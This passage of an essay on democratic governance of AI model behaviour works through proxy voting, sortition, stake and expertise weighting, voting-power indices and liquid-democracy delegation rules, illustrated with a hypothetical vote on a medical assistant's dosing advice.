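| Patients' association | Yes | 420 | 60% | 84 |
| Nurses' body | Yes | 230 | 80% | 138 |
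| Safety group | No | 350 | 90% | 280 |

Counting supporters, "yes" wins by 650 to 350. With the corrected weights, "no" wins by 280 to 222. In a direct vote, 252 of the association's supporters, 184 of the nurses' and 35 of the safety group's would vote yes, so "no" would win by 529 to 471. The plain count gives the wrong result because it treats the association's many supporters as if they always agreed with it, when they did so only slightly more often than not. If every proxy had the same rate of agreement, the correction would not change the result.

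The theorem assumes that each voter has a fixed probability of agreeing with each representative and backs the one they are most likely to agree with. It also assumes that each voter's probabilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, that a representative's supporters agree or disagree with the representative independently of each other on any one question, and that referendums are almost never nearly tied. "Referendum" here means the vote that people would cast if they had studied the question carefully, so an ordinary poll of busy users could come out differently even if all these assumptions held.

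Independence is the assumption a developer should worry about. Supporters of a patients' association have a lot in common, so on a question that affects them all, such as whether the assistant should mention cheaper generic drugs, most of them might disagree with the association's leadership at the same time. A larger electorate would not help, because the disagreements no longer cancel out.

Soh Voutsa mentions surveys and forecasts as sources for the agreement rates, and also a mechanism that gives people a reason to report them honestly. An AI developer could start by surveying a random sample of each proxy's supporters on a few past clauses, which would be practical and also give the proxies useful information. Soh Voutsa extends the theorem to ballots with more than two options, where representatives either approve as many options as they like or grade each one.

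### When a bundle of issues defeats the majority

Supporters of a proxy who votes on several questions must accept or reject the proxy's positions as a whole. Abramowitz and Mattei (2024), in *Flexible representative democracy*, use an example with five voters to show how bad the results can be. Suppose the issues are whether the assistant may state maximum doses, discuss children's doses and suggest alternatives to a prescribed drug.

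| Voter | Maximum doses | Children's doses | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yes has a majority of three to two on each of the three issues. Suppose two proxies stand, one who always votes yes and one who always votes no. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the no proxy on two issues, so they choose that proxy, who then casts three of the five votes and wins every issue for no. Every decision goes against the majority, even though every voter chose the proxy they agreed with on more issues.

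The problem arises because most voters are in the minority on most issues. Abramowitz and Mattei also give a larger version with eleven voters and eleven issues, in which seven voters prefer a candidate who opposes the majority on every issue. They conclude that if an election rule always elects the candidate who beats every other head to head, it cannot guarantee that the majority gets its way on even a small share of issues.

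Pivato and Soh Voutsa's corrected weights happen to fix the result in the small example. The no proxy's three supporters agree with it two-thirds of the time, so its weight is 3 × (4/3 − 1) = 1. The yes proxy's two supporters always agree with it, so its weight is 2. Yes wins every issue by 2 to 1, the same margin as in a direct vote. This works because exactly two of the no proxy's three supporters agree with it on each issue.

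If voters 1, 2 and 3 all wanted yes on maximum doses and no on the rest, the average agreement and the weights would be unchanged, and yes would again win on every issue. But a direct vote on children's doses would now go to no, by three to two. The disagreements are concentrated on one issue, which the independence assumption rules out, and the developer can't tell from a single corrected weight which issue it is.

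### Moving votes issue by issue

The more direct fix is to let people choose a different proxy for each issue. If voter 1 gives the question about maximum doses to the yes proxy and leaves the other two questions with the no proxy, and voters 2 and 3 do the same for the issue each cares about, yes wins each issue by three to two. *Votiverse* lets a user name one proxy for everything, another for a topic and a third for a single issue, and the most specific instruction applies. Delegations for a single issue expire after the decision.

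Delegating by topic takes less effort, and Ford recommends it for voters without time to follow every subject. A voter might choose a local doctor for healthcare and a small-business owner for the economy. This helps when people disagree with their proxy on some topics but not others. In the example, all three questions are about medicines, so a voter with one proxy for that topic would be no better off.

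Abramowitz and Mattei's own proposal, *flexible representative democracy*, keeps a fixed set of elected representatives. Each voter has one vote on each issue, which is divided equally among all the representatives by default. A voter who cares about an issue can instead give that vote to any representative or divide it among several. In one variant, the representatives first cast public votes that they cannot change, and voters then have some time to reassign their own votes. Voters therefore know exactly how their votes will count and don't have to predict how the representatives will vote.

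Suppose the five voters have elected three representatives, two of whom oppose stating maximum doses. By default, each voter's vote is split equally among the representatives, so yes has 5 × 1/3 = 1.67 votes and no has 3.33. If two of the three voters who want yes move their votes to the representative who agrees with them, yes has those 2 votes plus a third of each of the other three, and wins by 3 to 2. If the two voters who want no also move their votes to representatives who agree with them, yes wins only if all three of its supporters move theirs.

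A small but active group can also use this flexibility against the majority. Suppose there are 21 representatives and 1,000 users, 600 of whom favour a clause. If all 400 opponents move their votes and none of the 600 do, then under Abramowitz and Mattei's condition the majority is safe only if at least 18 of the 21 representatives agree with it. Ordinary proxy voting protects inactive users even less, because it has no default and people who name no proxy count for nothing. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that some would welcome a result in which people who care strongly overrule people who hardly care. On a question about drug safety, though, it's hard to be sure that inactive users are indifferent, since they may not know there was a vote.

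Moving votes issue by issue demands a lot of voters' attention. Abramowitz and Mattei simulated 301 voters who elected 21 representatives from 60 candidates to decide 150 issues, and measured how often the result matched what the majority wanted. Moving votes made little difference when fewer than 20% of voters did it. It raised agreement by about ten percentage points when 60% did it and by nearly twenty when 80% did, and when everybody did it the result always matched a direct vote. But if 60% of the 301 voters act on all 150 issues, they make about 27,000 separate decisions, compared with 301 if each voter chooses one permanent proxy.

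In the same simulations, permanent proxies brought no visible benefit over giving the representatives equal votes. This seems to contradict Cohensius and colleagues, who found large gains, but the difference lies mostly in what each study assumes about opinion. Cohensius and colleagues placed opinions on a line, where someone close to a voter is close on everything the line covers. Abramowitz and Mattei decided every preference by coin toss. With no pattern in voters' views, a candidate who agrees with a voter on 90 issues is no more likely than anyone else to agree on the 91st. Real opinions fall between these extremes, and the French ballots and sushi rankings suggest that they usually have enough order for permanent proxies to help.

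Before choosing a design, a developer can run a pilot survey to test how predictable users' opinions are. If a user's answers on half of the clauses predict their answers on the other half, permanent proxies should work reasonably well. Users could delegate separately on the clauses where the prediction fails. Delegation also requires a representative who shares the user's view. In the simulations, at least one of the 21 representatives always took the majority's side, but if the list had only three organisations, all of them might vote no on a clause that most users support.

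### Chosen proxies or a panel drawn by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) for drawing representatives at random instead of choosing them. Elections favour people who are ambitious, confident and well connected, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of taking part. Landemore also argues that a randomly drawn assembly brings together people who think differently, and that this variety helps it solve problems. The Stanford forum on AI agents had some of these advantages because it used a representative sample.

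The argument applies especially to AI, because organisations with strong views about chatbots may be quite unlike the people who use them, and choosing a panel by lottery bypasses those organisations. Panel members can also change their minds during the discussion, whereas a proxy who promised supporters an 8 may feel unable to accept a 6.

Those who want representatives to be chosen reply that a panel member may resemble users without being answerable to them. Users didn't pick that person and can't withdraw their support, and the panel's members face no consequences if it decides badly. Miller's proposal for instant recall was meant to prevent this, and in Abramowitz and Mattei's system voters can take away all of a representative's weight without waiting for an election. Choosing representatives also protects small groups more reliably. If 4% of users have a rare illness, a random panel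 of 50 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. A quota could prevent that, but only if the organisers thought of the illness. Among 1,000 users, the same 4% could all back one proxy, who would then have 40 votes.

Revel, Boehmer and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Representative Bodies*, try to put such arguments on a common footing. They start from a table of how likely each person is to choose each other person as a representative, which gives everyone an expected share of support. They then propose five properties, or axioms, for comparing methods:

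- *Proportionality*: voting weight should be close to the share of support.
- *Diversity*: anyone with some support should expect some weight.
- *Monotonicity*: gaining support while nobody else does should never reduce a person's weight.
- *Faithfulness*: a person with more support than another should not have less weight.
- *Effectiveness*: a small coalition should be able to reach a majority, so that the body doesn't get stuck.

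In their example with five people, the largest gap between anyone's share of support and share of weight is 16 percentage points under a lottery. Under proxy voting, it ranges from 13 to 33 points depending on who may stand, but falls to 6 if votes can be passed on. The lottery's gap comes from a person with 4% of the support who has the same 20% chance of a seat as everyone else. Landemore would be unlikely to call that a fault, since equal chances are the purpose of the lottery. The measure also averages over many hypothetical draws, so a panel of one person scores as well as a panel of all five. A developer draws only once, so relying on a panel of one would be unwise.

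The example also shows a weakness in proxy voting. If everyone may stand except the person with the least support, the most popular person, with an expected 1.67 votes out of 5, gets only 1, because a colleague who would often have supported them is also standing. A moderate with an expected 1.07 votes gets 1.5 because of the excluded person's vote. This violates faithfulness. A lottery can't violate it, but only because it ignores support and gives everyone the same expected weight. Revel and colleagues leave open which methods satisfy the axioms in general.

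The two designs differ greatly in effectiveness. Any two of the three organisations in the medication vote have a majority between them, while a panel of 100 needs 51 members to agree. The organisations could therefore settle a clause in an afternoon, but a company that wanted a particular answer would have to win over only two of them.

Cohensius and colleagues suggest drawing the panel by lot, then letting everyone else choose a panellist to support and weighting the panellists accordingly. On a single scale, the gain in accuracy could be large. If users are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the median of nine random panellists typically misses the true median by about 1.5 points. If everyone backs the nearest panellist, the typical error falls to about 0.7. With 99 panellists, the figures are 0.5 and 0.07. The gain is this large because the weighted panel needs only one member close to the middle,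 while the unweighted panel relies on its members' errors averaging out.

People outside the panel would gain a representative whom they had picked and could leave, and nobody could get onto the list through money or fame. But the members would have to publish their positions and users would have to read them, and ninety-nine statements is too many for most people. A developer would probably have to group similar statements or match users with panellists through a short questionnaire, which would give whoever wrote it some of the power that the lottery was meant to take away.

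## Deciding who counts and by how much

The medication vote counted each of the 1,000 users once, and the proxies' weights followed from that. A developer could instead give more votes to people with more at stake, to groups that rarely take part, or to people who know the subject. The developer also has to decide whether people who never use the assistant should get one.

### One person, one vote

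The usual argument for equal votes starts from equal respect. If everyone's interests deserve the same consideration, nobody should have more say over a shared decision than anyone else. Equal votes are also simple to run, because the developer only has to check that each voter is real and eligible. Nobody gains by claiming a greater need or better judgment.

The main objection to equal votes is that decisions seldom affect everyone equally. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters a lot to the one person who supports it and very little to the two who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everyone loses on the issue that matters most to them. If each person's vote is weighted by how much the proposal affects them, all three pass.

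### Weight by stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A stake is the difference a decision makes to someone's interests, and strong feelings alone don't create one. They treat "one person, one vote" as a special case that suits general elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly comparable.

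They give three arguments. Letting people with little at stake outvote those with a lot shows the second group too little respect. People also control more of their own lives if they have more say over what affects them most. The last argument is a theorem about results. Take two options, *x* and *y*, and let *I*(*x*) stand for how well a person fares under *x*. Give each person the weight

|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|,

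where *f* is a function that can make gains to badly off people count for more. If people vote for whichever option is better for them, the votes for *x* add up to the total gain of those who do better under *x*, and the votes for *y* add up to the total loss of those who do worse. So *x* wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses.

Suppose the medication ballot includes a rule that the assistant must ask what else a user takes before it gives a dose. Of the 1,000 users, 150 take several drugs, and each of them gains 8 points from the rule on some scale of well-being. The other 850 lose 1 point each because they have to answer an extra question. With equal votes, the rule fails by 850 to 150. If votes are weighted by stake and *f* leaves the figures unchanged, it passes by 1,200 to 850.

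Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a developer able to measure stakes this well would still need a vote, because a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone without showing which option they prefer. A developer might know that people on several drugs have the most at stake without knowing whether they would welcome the question or find it a nuisance. The theorem also needs a separate stake for every person and every pair of options. Three draft clauses make three pairs, so 1,000 users would require 3,000 numbers, many of them based on medical records. Angell and Huseby, who support weighting by stake, accept that collecting the data might intrude too far on people's privacy.

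They also object to the function *f*, because it builds one theory of justice into the count when people disagree about justice and ought to settle that disagreement together. This is a serious problem for a company with users worldwide, since the company would be choosing the theory for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula measures how much a decision changes someone's situation, so if two people are equally well-off, it gives more weight to one who is affected hugely than to one who is barely affected. The critics' objection that the two would get equal weight is therefore weaker.

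Weighting by stake could also favour the rich, since a drug company might lose millions over one default setting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes in terms of human flourishing rather than money, and Angell and Huseby add that a large sum may represent a weaker interest than a poor community's interest in its way of life. Somebody still has to compare these interests, and the drug company has the money to argue for its own.

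### Letting people state their own stakes

If the developer asked users how much each question mattered to them, anyone could claim the maximum. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that avoids this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that someone with many large stakes then has less say over each than someone with only a few. But the proposal has practical advantages for a developer with dozens of clauses to decide. It requires no private data, and a user who exaggerates on one clause has less influence on the others.

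In *quadratic voting*, casting *v* votes for one option takes *v*² tokens, so one vote takes 1 token, two take 4 and ten take 100. A user with 100 tokens can cast ten votes for a single option or five for each of four options. A minority that cares strongly about something can still concentrate its votes, but each additional vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tested the method on a platform called Inclusive.AI with 114 Americans who use generative AI. Participants discussed GPT-4's account of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate, first with a chatbot and then with each other. They then voted on how such models should change. The researchers randomly assigned them to quadratic voting or to weighted voting, in which each token is one vote. Participants either all had the same number of tokens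 or were in a group where 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens. The researchers report the average share of tokens that participants gave to each option:

| Method | Tokens | Keep current model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analyse emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Equal | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic | 20/80 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted | Equal | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
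| Weighted | 20/80 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

"More specific facts" leads in every row, but these averages count each participant equally, however many tokens they held. They determine the winner only under weighted voting with equal tokens, where vote totals are proportional to the averages. In the weighted 20/80 group, about six of the 28 participants held 80% of the tokens. If those six gave 20% of their tokens to facts and 40% to emotions, while the other 22 gave 46% to facts and 20% to emotions, the averages would be about 40% and 24%, as in the table, but emotions would win with 36% of all tokens against 25% for facts.

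Under quadratic voting, the option with the highest average share of tokens can lose, even when everyone has the same number of tokens. Suppose one person puts all 100 tokens on option A. Two others each put 49 on option B, then one puts their remaining 51 on C and the other puts theirs on D. A has the highest average share, but B wins with 14 votes to A's 10.

Under weighted voting, the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions fell from ten points to five. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to concentrated voting power. But their averages ignore how many tokens people held, so they can't show how the extra tokens affected the result. With no more than 30 people in each group, a change of five points could also easily be chance.

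The experiment provides better evidence about how participants felt. Participants with equal tokens rated the process about 0.8 points higher for political equality on a five-point scale. Quadratic voting and equal tokens both reduced worries about unexpected outcomes. All four designs received overall ratings close to 4 out of 5, and quadratic voting with unequal tokens was rated highest, at 4.17.

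### People who do not use the model

Under the *all-affected principle*, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Medication advice from a chatbot affects people whether or not they have an account, including children whose parents ask about a dose, pharmacists who take calls from users it refers to them, and hospital staff who treat patients harmed by its mistakes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts everyone whom an AI system affects as a stakeholder, which can include the public at large.

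In one respect, non-users have a stronger claim to a vote than users, because they can't leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat the ability to leave as a form of power, though often a poor substitute for a vote. A user who dislikes the assistant's caution can switch to a competitor, but that option doesn't protect a child who receives the wrong dose because of its advice.

The principle has no obvious boundary, since a widely used chatbot could affect almost anyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, concludes that only Goodin's expansive reading of it is coherent, and that this reading can't be used to decide where an electorate should end. It also points out that if the right to take part depends on people's interests, equal votes don't obviously follow. A pharmacist who takes ten calls a day has more at stake than someone who might one day hear bad advice second-hand.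 A developer that admits non-users to the vote because the model affects them has therefore accepted part of the argument for weighting by stake.

A developer could reasonably choose the voters separately for each question. A default for the assistant's tone affects almost nobody but its users, so the vote could be limited to them. Rules about medicines or political persuasion affect many other people, so the developer could open those votes to anyone who registers.

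Probably few non-users would register on their own. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, other civil-society organisations or regulators could represent the wider public. But in a support-weighted vote, these bodies would need supporters, and young children can't choose a proxy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of people who can't represent themselves to the trustee most likely to look after their interests. For children, that wouldn't automatically be a parent, and on the main political questions their share of the votes would be spread over the whole electorate.

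If the developer gave a children's charity 200 votes on this basis, the charity could decide a close result even if nobody had chosen it to represent them. Bachmann and colleagues would have the public set such weights, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That would at least take the choice away from the developer.

### Correcting for who took part

Equal votes can give a lopsided result if some groups rarely take part. Survey researchers usually correct for this by weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the participants. If people over 65 are 20% of eligible users but only 10% of voters, each of their votes counts as 2 and everyone else's as 0.89. Supporters can argue that this restores equality among everyone eligible.

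Critics can reply that this weighting assumes the older people who voted think like those who didn't. The developer also chooses which characteristics to correct for, and might include age but overlook chronic illness. Under support-weighting, an older supporter would bring a proxy more than twice as many votes as a younger one, so organisations would have a reason to recruit older supporters.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied a similar correction to the people who rate a model's answers. They used the PRISM data, with 1,394 raters, and designed a lottery for drawing panels of 145 that roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. Of all the lotteries that met the quotas, they used the one that gave the least likely rater the best possible chance, then the second least likely,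 and so on. Instead of drawing a panel, they could then train on everyone and weight each rater by their chance of selection:

training loss = Σ *π*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ *π*ᵢ.

Here *π*ᵢ is rater *i*'s chance of selection and *L*ᵢ is the model's average error on that rater's comparisons. A rater with a 30% chance counts three times as much as one with a 10% chance, no matter how many comparisons each made. The chances add up to 145, so this loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

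The researchers also drew one actual panel and trained a model on its members alone. For comparison, they trained one model on all the raters without weights and another on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM provides as representative of the United States. They tested the models against the 75 clauses of the constitution that the public helped write for Anthropic in 2023. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers five times.

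With a model of eight billion parameters, the weighted version beat the unweighted version in 52.0% of comparisons. The single panel beat the unweighted version in 61.8% and beat the American subset in 57.6%. On a 0-to-4 score based on the rankings, the panel averaged 2.46, the subset 2.12, the weighted version 2.01 and the unweighted version 1.93. Weighting raised the score by 0.04 points for a model with one billion parameters and by 0.08 for the largest.

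The effect of weighting is therefore small, and demographics may not explain all of it. In the unweighted version, raters who made more comparisons counted for more, so the weighted version corrected for that as well as for demographics.

The panel's larger advantage is puzzling, because the weighted loss is an average over all possible panels. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, and it may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the weighted model trained on each of its 57,750 only twice. The panel's model stayed ahead when they shortened its training, though it still trained on each comparison about 12 times. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so the panel matched the country's demographics better than it represented the country's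 public.

### Extra weight for expertise

On a question with a right answer, such as whether two drugs interact, there is a precise case for giving experts more weight. Suppose voters make their mistakes independently and each has a known probability *p* of being right. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives the weights that make the group most likely to be right:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. If both answers are equally likely at the start, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p* / (1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the rule.

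An expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a weaker voter who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. Five weaker voters who agree with each other have combined odds of 1.5⁵ = 7.6, so the expert outweighs them. Six have combined odds of 1.5⁶ = 11.4 and outweigh the expert. Each weight is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 2.20 for the expert, 2.03 for the five and 2.43 for the six. Someone who is right half the time has no weight, and if someone is right less often than that, the rule counts their vote for the opposite side.

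In practice, the developer has to estimate *p*. If the expert is really right 80% of the time, the expert's odds are 4, and four of the weaker voters should win because their combined odds are 5.1. A developer that believed the 90% figure would let the expert overrule them. Voters' errors may also be linked. Six nurses who learned from the same textbook may all make the same mistake, so their votes contain less evidence than the calculation assumes.

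None of this carries over to preferences, because *p* has no meaning without a right answer. A pharmacologist can't be right 90% of the time about how much risk other adults should accept. In *Towards Group Learning*, judges estimate experts' competence from how often they expect to agree with them. A developer who did the same with preferences would favour conventional views, as support-weighting can on long ballots.

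In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject the idea because knowing how to reach a goal doesn't give someone the right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should influence decisions by persuading voters, though they accept that extra weight may be justified when everyone wants the same thing. A developer could ask pharmacologists how often the assistant gets doses wrong, combine their answers using log-odds weights, and publish the result. Users could then vote, with equal weights, on how many errors they would accept in exchange for quicker answers.

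### Weight is not power

A proxy's weight may be a poor guide to how often it can change the result. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, define the *Banzhaf index* as the probability that a vote is decisive if everyone else votes yes or no at random. In the medication vote, the three proxies have 420, 230 and 350 votes, so any two of them form a majority. Each proxy is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so all three have an index of 1/2. If 81 users move from the safety group to the patients' association, the association has 501 votes and an index of 1. The safety group still has 269 votes, but it and the nurses' body now have an index of zero.

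A proxy can also be powerless when nobody has a majority. Gelman and colleagues give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where 15 are needed to win. Any two of the three larger members have enough votes together, but the smallest can't bring any one of them up to 15. If each vote stood for 100 supporters, 200 people would have a proxy who could never affect the result.

The index does not account for the proxies' preferences. If the patients' association and the safety group always disagree, the nurses' body decides every question, although its index is no higher than theirs. Passing votes along chains of delegates can concentrate power further.

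A developer can't choose weights that give three proxies power in proportion to their support because, leaving ties aside, either any two of them can win together or one wins alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would keep the weights themselves proportional and accept the mismatch, which shrinks in large electorates. When positions are on a numerical scale, taking their weighted mean avoids the problem. A one-point change in the association's position moves the result by 0.42 points, and the same change by the nurses' body moves it by 0.23.

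### The square-root law

The British scientist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that proportional weights give members of large groups too much power. Suppose each proxy's supporters vote among themselves and the proxy casts all its votes for the winning side. A supporter can change the final result only if their vote decides the group's vote and the group's votes decide the overall result. If the *n* supporters each vote by tossing a coin, each has a chance of about 0.8/√*n* of deciding the group's vote, which is 8% in a group of 100 and 4% in a group of 400.

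With many proxies and no dominant one, a proxy's power is roughly proportional to its weight *w*. A supporter's power is then proportional to *w*/√*n*, where *n* is the proxy's number of supporters. To make all supporters equally powerful, the developer would set each weight in proportion to √*n*. A proxy with 400 supporters would have twice the weight of one with 100, instead of four times.

In the same model, if all 1,000 users voted directly by tossing coins, each would have about a 2.5% chance of deciding the result. If they were divided among the three organisations, each voting as a bloc, the average chance would fall to 2.2%, though it would rise to 2.6% for supporters of the nurses' body. Gelman shows in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* that people can gain power by forming blocs while reducing the average power of all voters.

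The square-root law assumes that people vote independently and at random, as if tossing coins. The winning side then leads by about 8 votes on average in a group of 100 and by about 16 in a group of 400, so the larger group gets twice the weight. But if 70% of supporters agree with their proxy, the leads are 40 and 160, and the larger group should get four times the weight. Maaser and Napel (2007), in *Equal Representation in Two tier Voting Systems*, warn that the rule can produce very unequal representation if voters lean even slightly to one side, or if their votes are slightly linked because they read the same newspapers.

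Gelman and colleagues tested the assumption on real elections. If people voted as if by coin flip, the winner's percentage lead would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of −0.5. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the exponent across states was −0.16, and in the other American and European elections they studied it was also closer to 0 than to −0.5. When they removed the national swings and shuffled congressional districts at random among the states, the exponent was −0.49. Because real votes are correlated, they conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair.

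A proxy's supporters are even less like independent coin tosses, because they chose the proxy for its views. Square-root weights would also reward organisations for splitting up. A body with 400 supporters would have a weight of 20, but four bodies of 100 would have 10 each, or 40 in total. With one vote per supporter, the total would be 400 either way.

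## Letting delegated votes be passed on

In the medication vote, each organisation cast its supporters' votes itself. Liquid democracy would also let it pass those votes to another organisation. Suppose the nurses' body, with 230 supporters and a position of 5, passes its votes to the patients' association because it thinks the association knows more about this question. The association then has 650 votes for 8, against the safety group's 350 for 2, so the weighted median moves from 5 to 8 and the weighted mean rises from 5.21 to 5.90. The 230 supporters chose a proxy at 5, but their votes now count for 8, and some of them may never learn this.

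### From delegations to final weights

To count the votes, the developer follows each person's delegation until it reaches someone who has voted. A representative's final weight is their own vote, if they have one, plus the weights of everyone who delegates directly to them. If Dana and Eli delegate to Farid, and Farid and Gita delegate to the nurses' body, Farid passes on three votes and the nurses' body receives four.

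A chain may instead end with someone who neither votes nor delegates, and then nobody casts the votes passed along it. A chain may also form a circle. If the nurses' body and the patients' association named each other as a backup and both missed the deadline, their 650 votes would not be cast, and the safety group's 350 votes would set the result at 2. Christoff and Grossi treat everyone in such a *delegation cycle* as abstaining. Most platforms also discard the votes, according to Bersetche's *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation* (2022).

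Cycles do less harm in the voting software LiquidFeedback, because anyone who votes directly automatically suspends their own delegation on that question. If the patients' association votes, it breaks the cycle and casts all 650 votes. If the nurses' body then votes too, each casts only its own supporters' votes. Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, point out that people can therefore form short cycles on purpose, so that their votes are still cast if some of them forget to vote. (Nitsche co-wrote a book on the software's principles.) This fails if everyone in the cycle forgets, so a developer should warn them before the deadline.

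### What notice, recall or a ban would change

Supporters of the nurses' body who dislike the transfer can recall their delegation, which ends it, or vote directly, which suspends it for this question only. Either way, they have to find out about the transfer before the count, because a recall after that affects only later votes.

Suppose the developer tells all 230 supporters a week ahead that the nurses' body plans to pass on their votes. The median returns to 5 if at least 151 of them (66%) then vote directly for 5, because those votes and the safety group's 350 add up to more than 500. The developer could reverse the default and leave each vote with the nurses' body, at 5, unless the supporter agrees to the transfer. The association would then need at least 81 supporters (35%) to agree before the result moved to 8. If only one supporter in five answers such messages, the result is 8 under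 the first default and 5 under the second.

Banning onward delegation would not be enough to protect the supporters' choice of 5, because the nurses' body could still vote for 8 itself. If it had no time to study the question and abstained, the result would also be 8, because the association's 420 votes outnumber the safety group's 350. A ban does make responsibility clearer, since the nurses' body has to cast any vote for 8 under its own name. To protect the supporters' choice, the developer would also have to make proxies publish their ballots while supporters can still leave.

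### Ranked lists of delegates

Fewer votes are lost if people can name several delegates in order of preference. The developer then needs a rule for choosing which route a vote takes from delegate to delegate, and that rule can change who ends up casting it. Suppose Ana ranks Ben first and the safety group fourth, and her second and third choices abstain. Ben and any delegates her vote might reach through him also have ranked lists.

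| Route for Ana's vote | Rank of each choice | Sum of ranks | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Carla, Dan, patients' association | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Ben, nurses' body | 1, 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety group | 4 | 4 | 2 |

*Depth-first* delegation follows each person's highest-ranked choice that leads to a cast vote, so Ana's vote goes to 8. *Breadth-first* delegation takes the shortest route, so her vote goes to 2. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise called *MinSum*, which takes the route with the smallest sum of ranks, so her vote goes to 5.

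They compare such rules by several conditions, two of which conflict. A rule is *confluent* if all votes that pass through a person go on to the same representative as that person's own vote. Depth-first delegation fails this condition. For example, Ana and Ben might rank each other first, with the patients' association second for Ana and the safety group second for Ben. Ana's vote then goes through Ben to the safety group, but Ben's own vote goes through Ana to the patients' association.

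A rule is *copy-robust* if a person who delegates directly to a representative can't change the weight behind that representative's ballot by copying it and voting in person. Breadth-first delegation is not copy-robust. Suppose Ana ranks Ben first and the safety group, which votes for 2, second. Ben delegates to the patients' association, which votes for 8. Ana's vote goes to the safety group because it is one step away, while the patients' association is two steps away through Ben. If Ben instead votes for 8 in person, he and the safety group are both one step from Ana, so her vote follows her first choice and moves from 2 to 8. With a hundred followers like Ana, Ben could move a hundred votes this way.

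Brill and colleagues prove that no rule can meet both conditions if it compares routes only by the ranks along them. Their *BordaBranching* rule meets both, with suitable tie-breaking, because it chooses everyone's delegate together to minimize the total of all the ranks. But it produces long chains. The researchers tested the rules on 1,000 artificial networks of 1,000 people, each of whom had a 20% chance of voting directly.

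| Rule | Average steps to a representative | Average rank of the delegate used | Largest share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2% |
| MinSum | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2% |
| BordaBranching | 4.5 | 1.1 | 8% |

Depth-first delegation had even longer chains, averaging 5.0 steps, and a largest share of 7%. The drawback of breadth-first delegation is that it can use delegates whom voters ranked low. On a Facebook network of 63,731 people, the lowest-ranked delegate it used was, on average, somebody's 42nd choice, compared with seventh under MinSum. These are friendship networks with invented rankings, because Brill and colleagues knew of no real data on ranked delegation.

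For a vote on model behaviour, MinSum seems the most sensible of these rules. A user can hardly judge a representative who is five steps away, which is a bigger problem than the occasional person who gains votes by copying a ballot. A developer could also limit each list to three or four names.

### Split votes

Some designs let people divide a vote among several delegates. Splitting a vote between two extremes has the same effect as voting for the middle under a weighted mean, but not under a median. Suppose all 230 supporters of the nurses' body, at 5, give half a vote to the safety group, at 2, and half to the patients' association, at 8. The weighted mean stays at 5.21, because the average of 2 and 8 is 5. But the safety group now has 465 votes and the association has 535, so the median moves from 5 to 8.

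In Bersetche's version, people can also keep part of their vote and cast it themselves, and a small fraction of each delegated vote is lost at every step. With a 5% loss per step, a vote that travels three steps arrives with about 86% of its weight. Bersetche proves that with this loss there is always a stable arrangement, in which nobody wants to change their delegation. Without it, there may not be one. A developer would have to explain to users why someone whose representative is several steps away counts for less than one whole person, which seems a serious drawback to accept for stability.

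### Topic limits and expiry

Like *Votiverse*, LiquidFeedback lets people delegate separately by topic or by issue. Supporters could use the same divisions to limit which votes a delegate may pass on. For example, they might let the nurses' body pass on their votes about long-term medicines but not about children's doses.

Dividing a ballot too finely can produce contradictions when the questions are logically linked, a problem that Christoff and Grossi analyse. Suppose users vote on whether the assistant may state maximum doses, whether it may discuss medicines for children, and whether it may state maximum doses for children. Under the rules, the last must be allowed exactly when both of the others are. A user who gives each question to a different proxy could end up voting yes, yes and no, even though each proxy may have a consistent view. The developer can prevent this by keeping linked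 questions in one topic.

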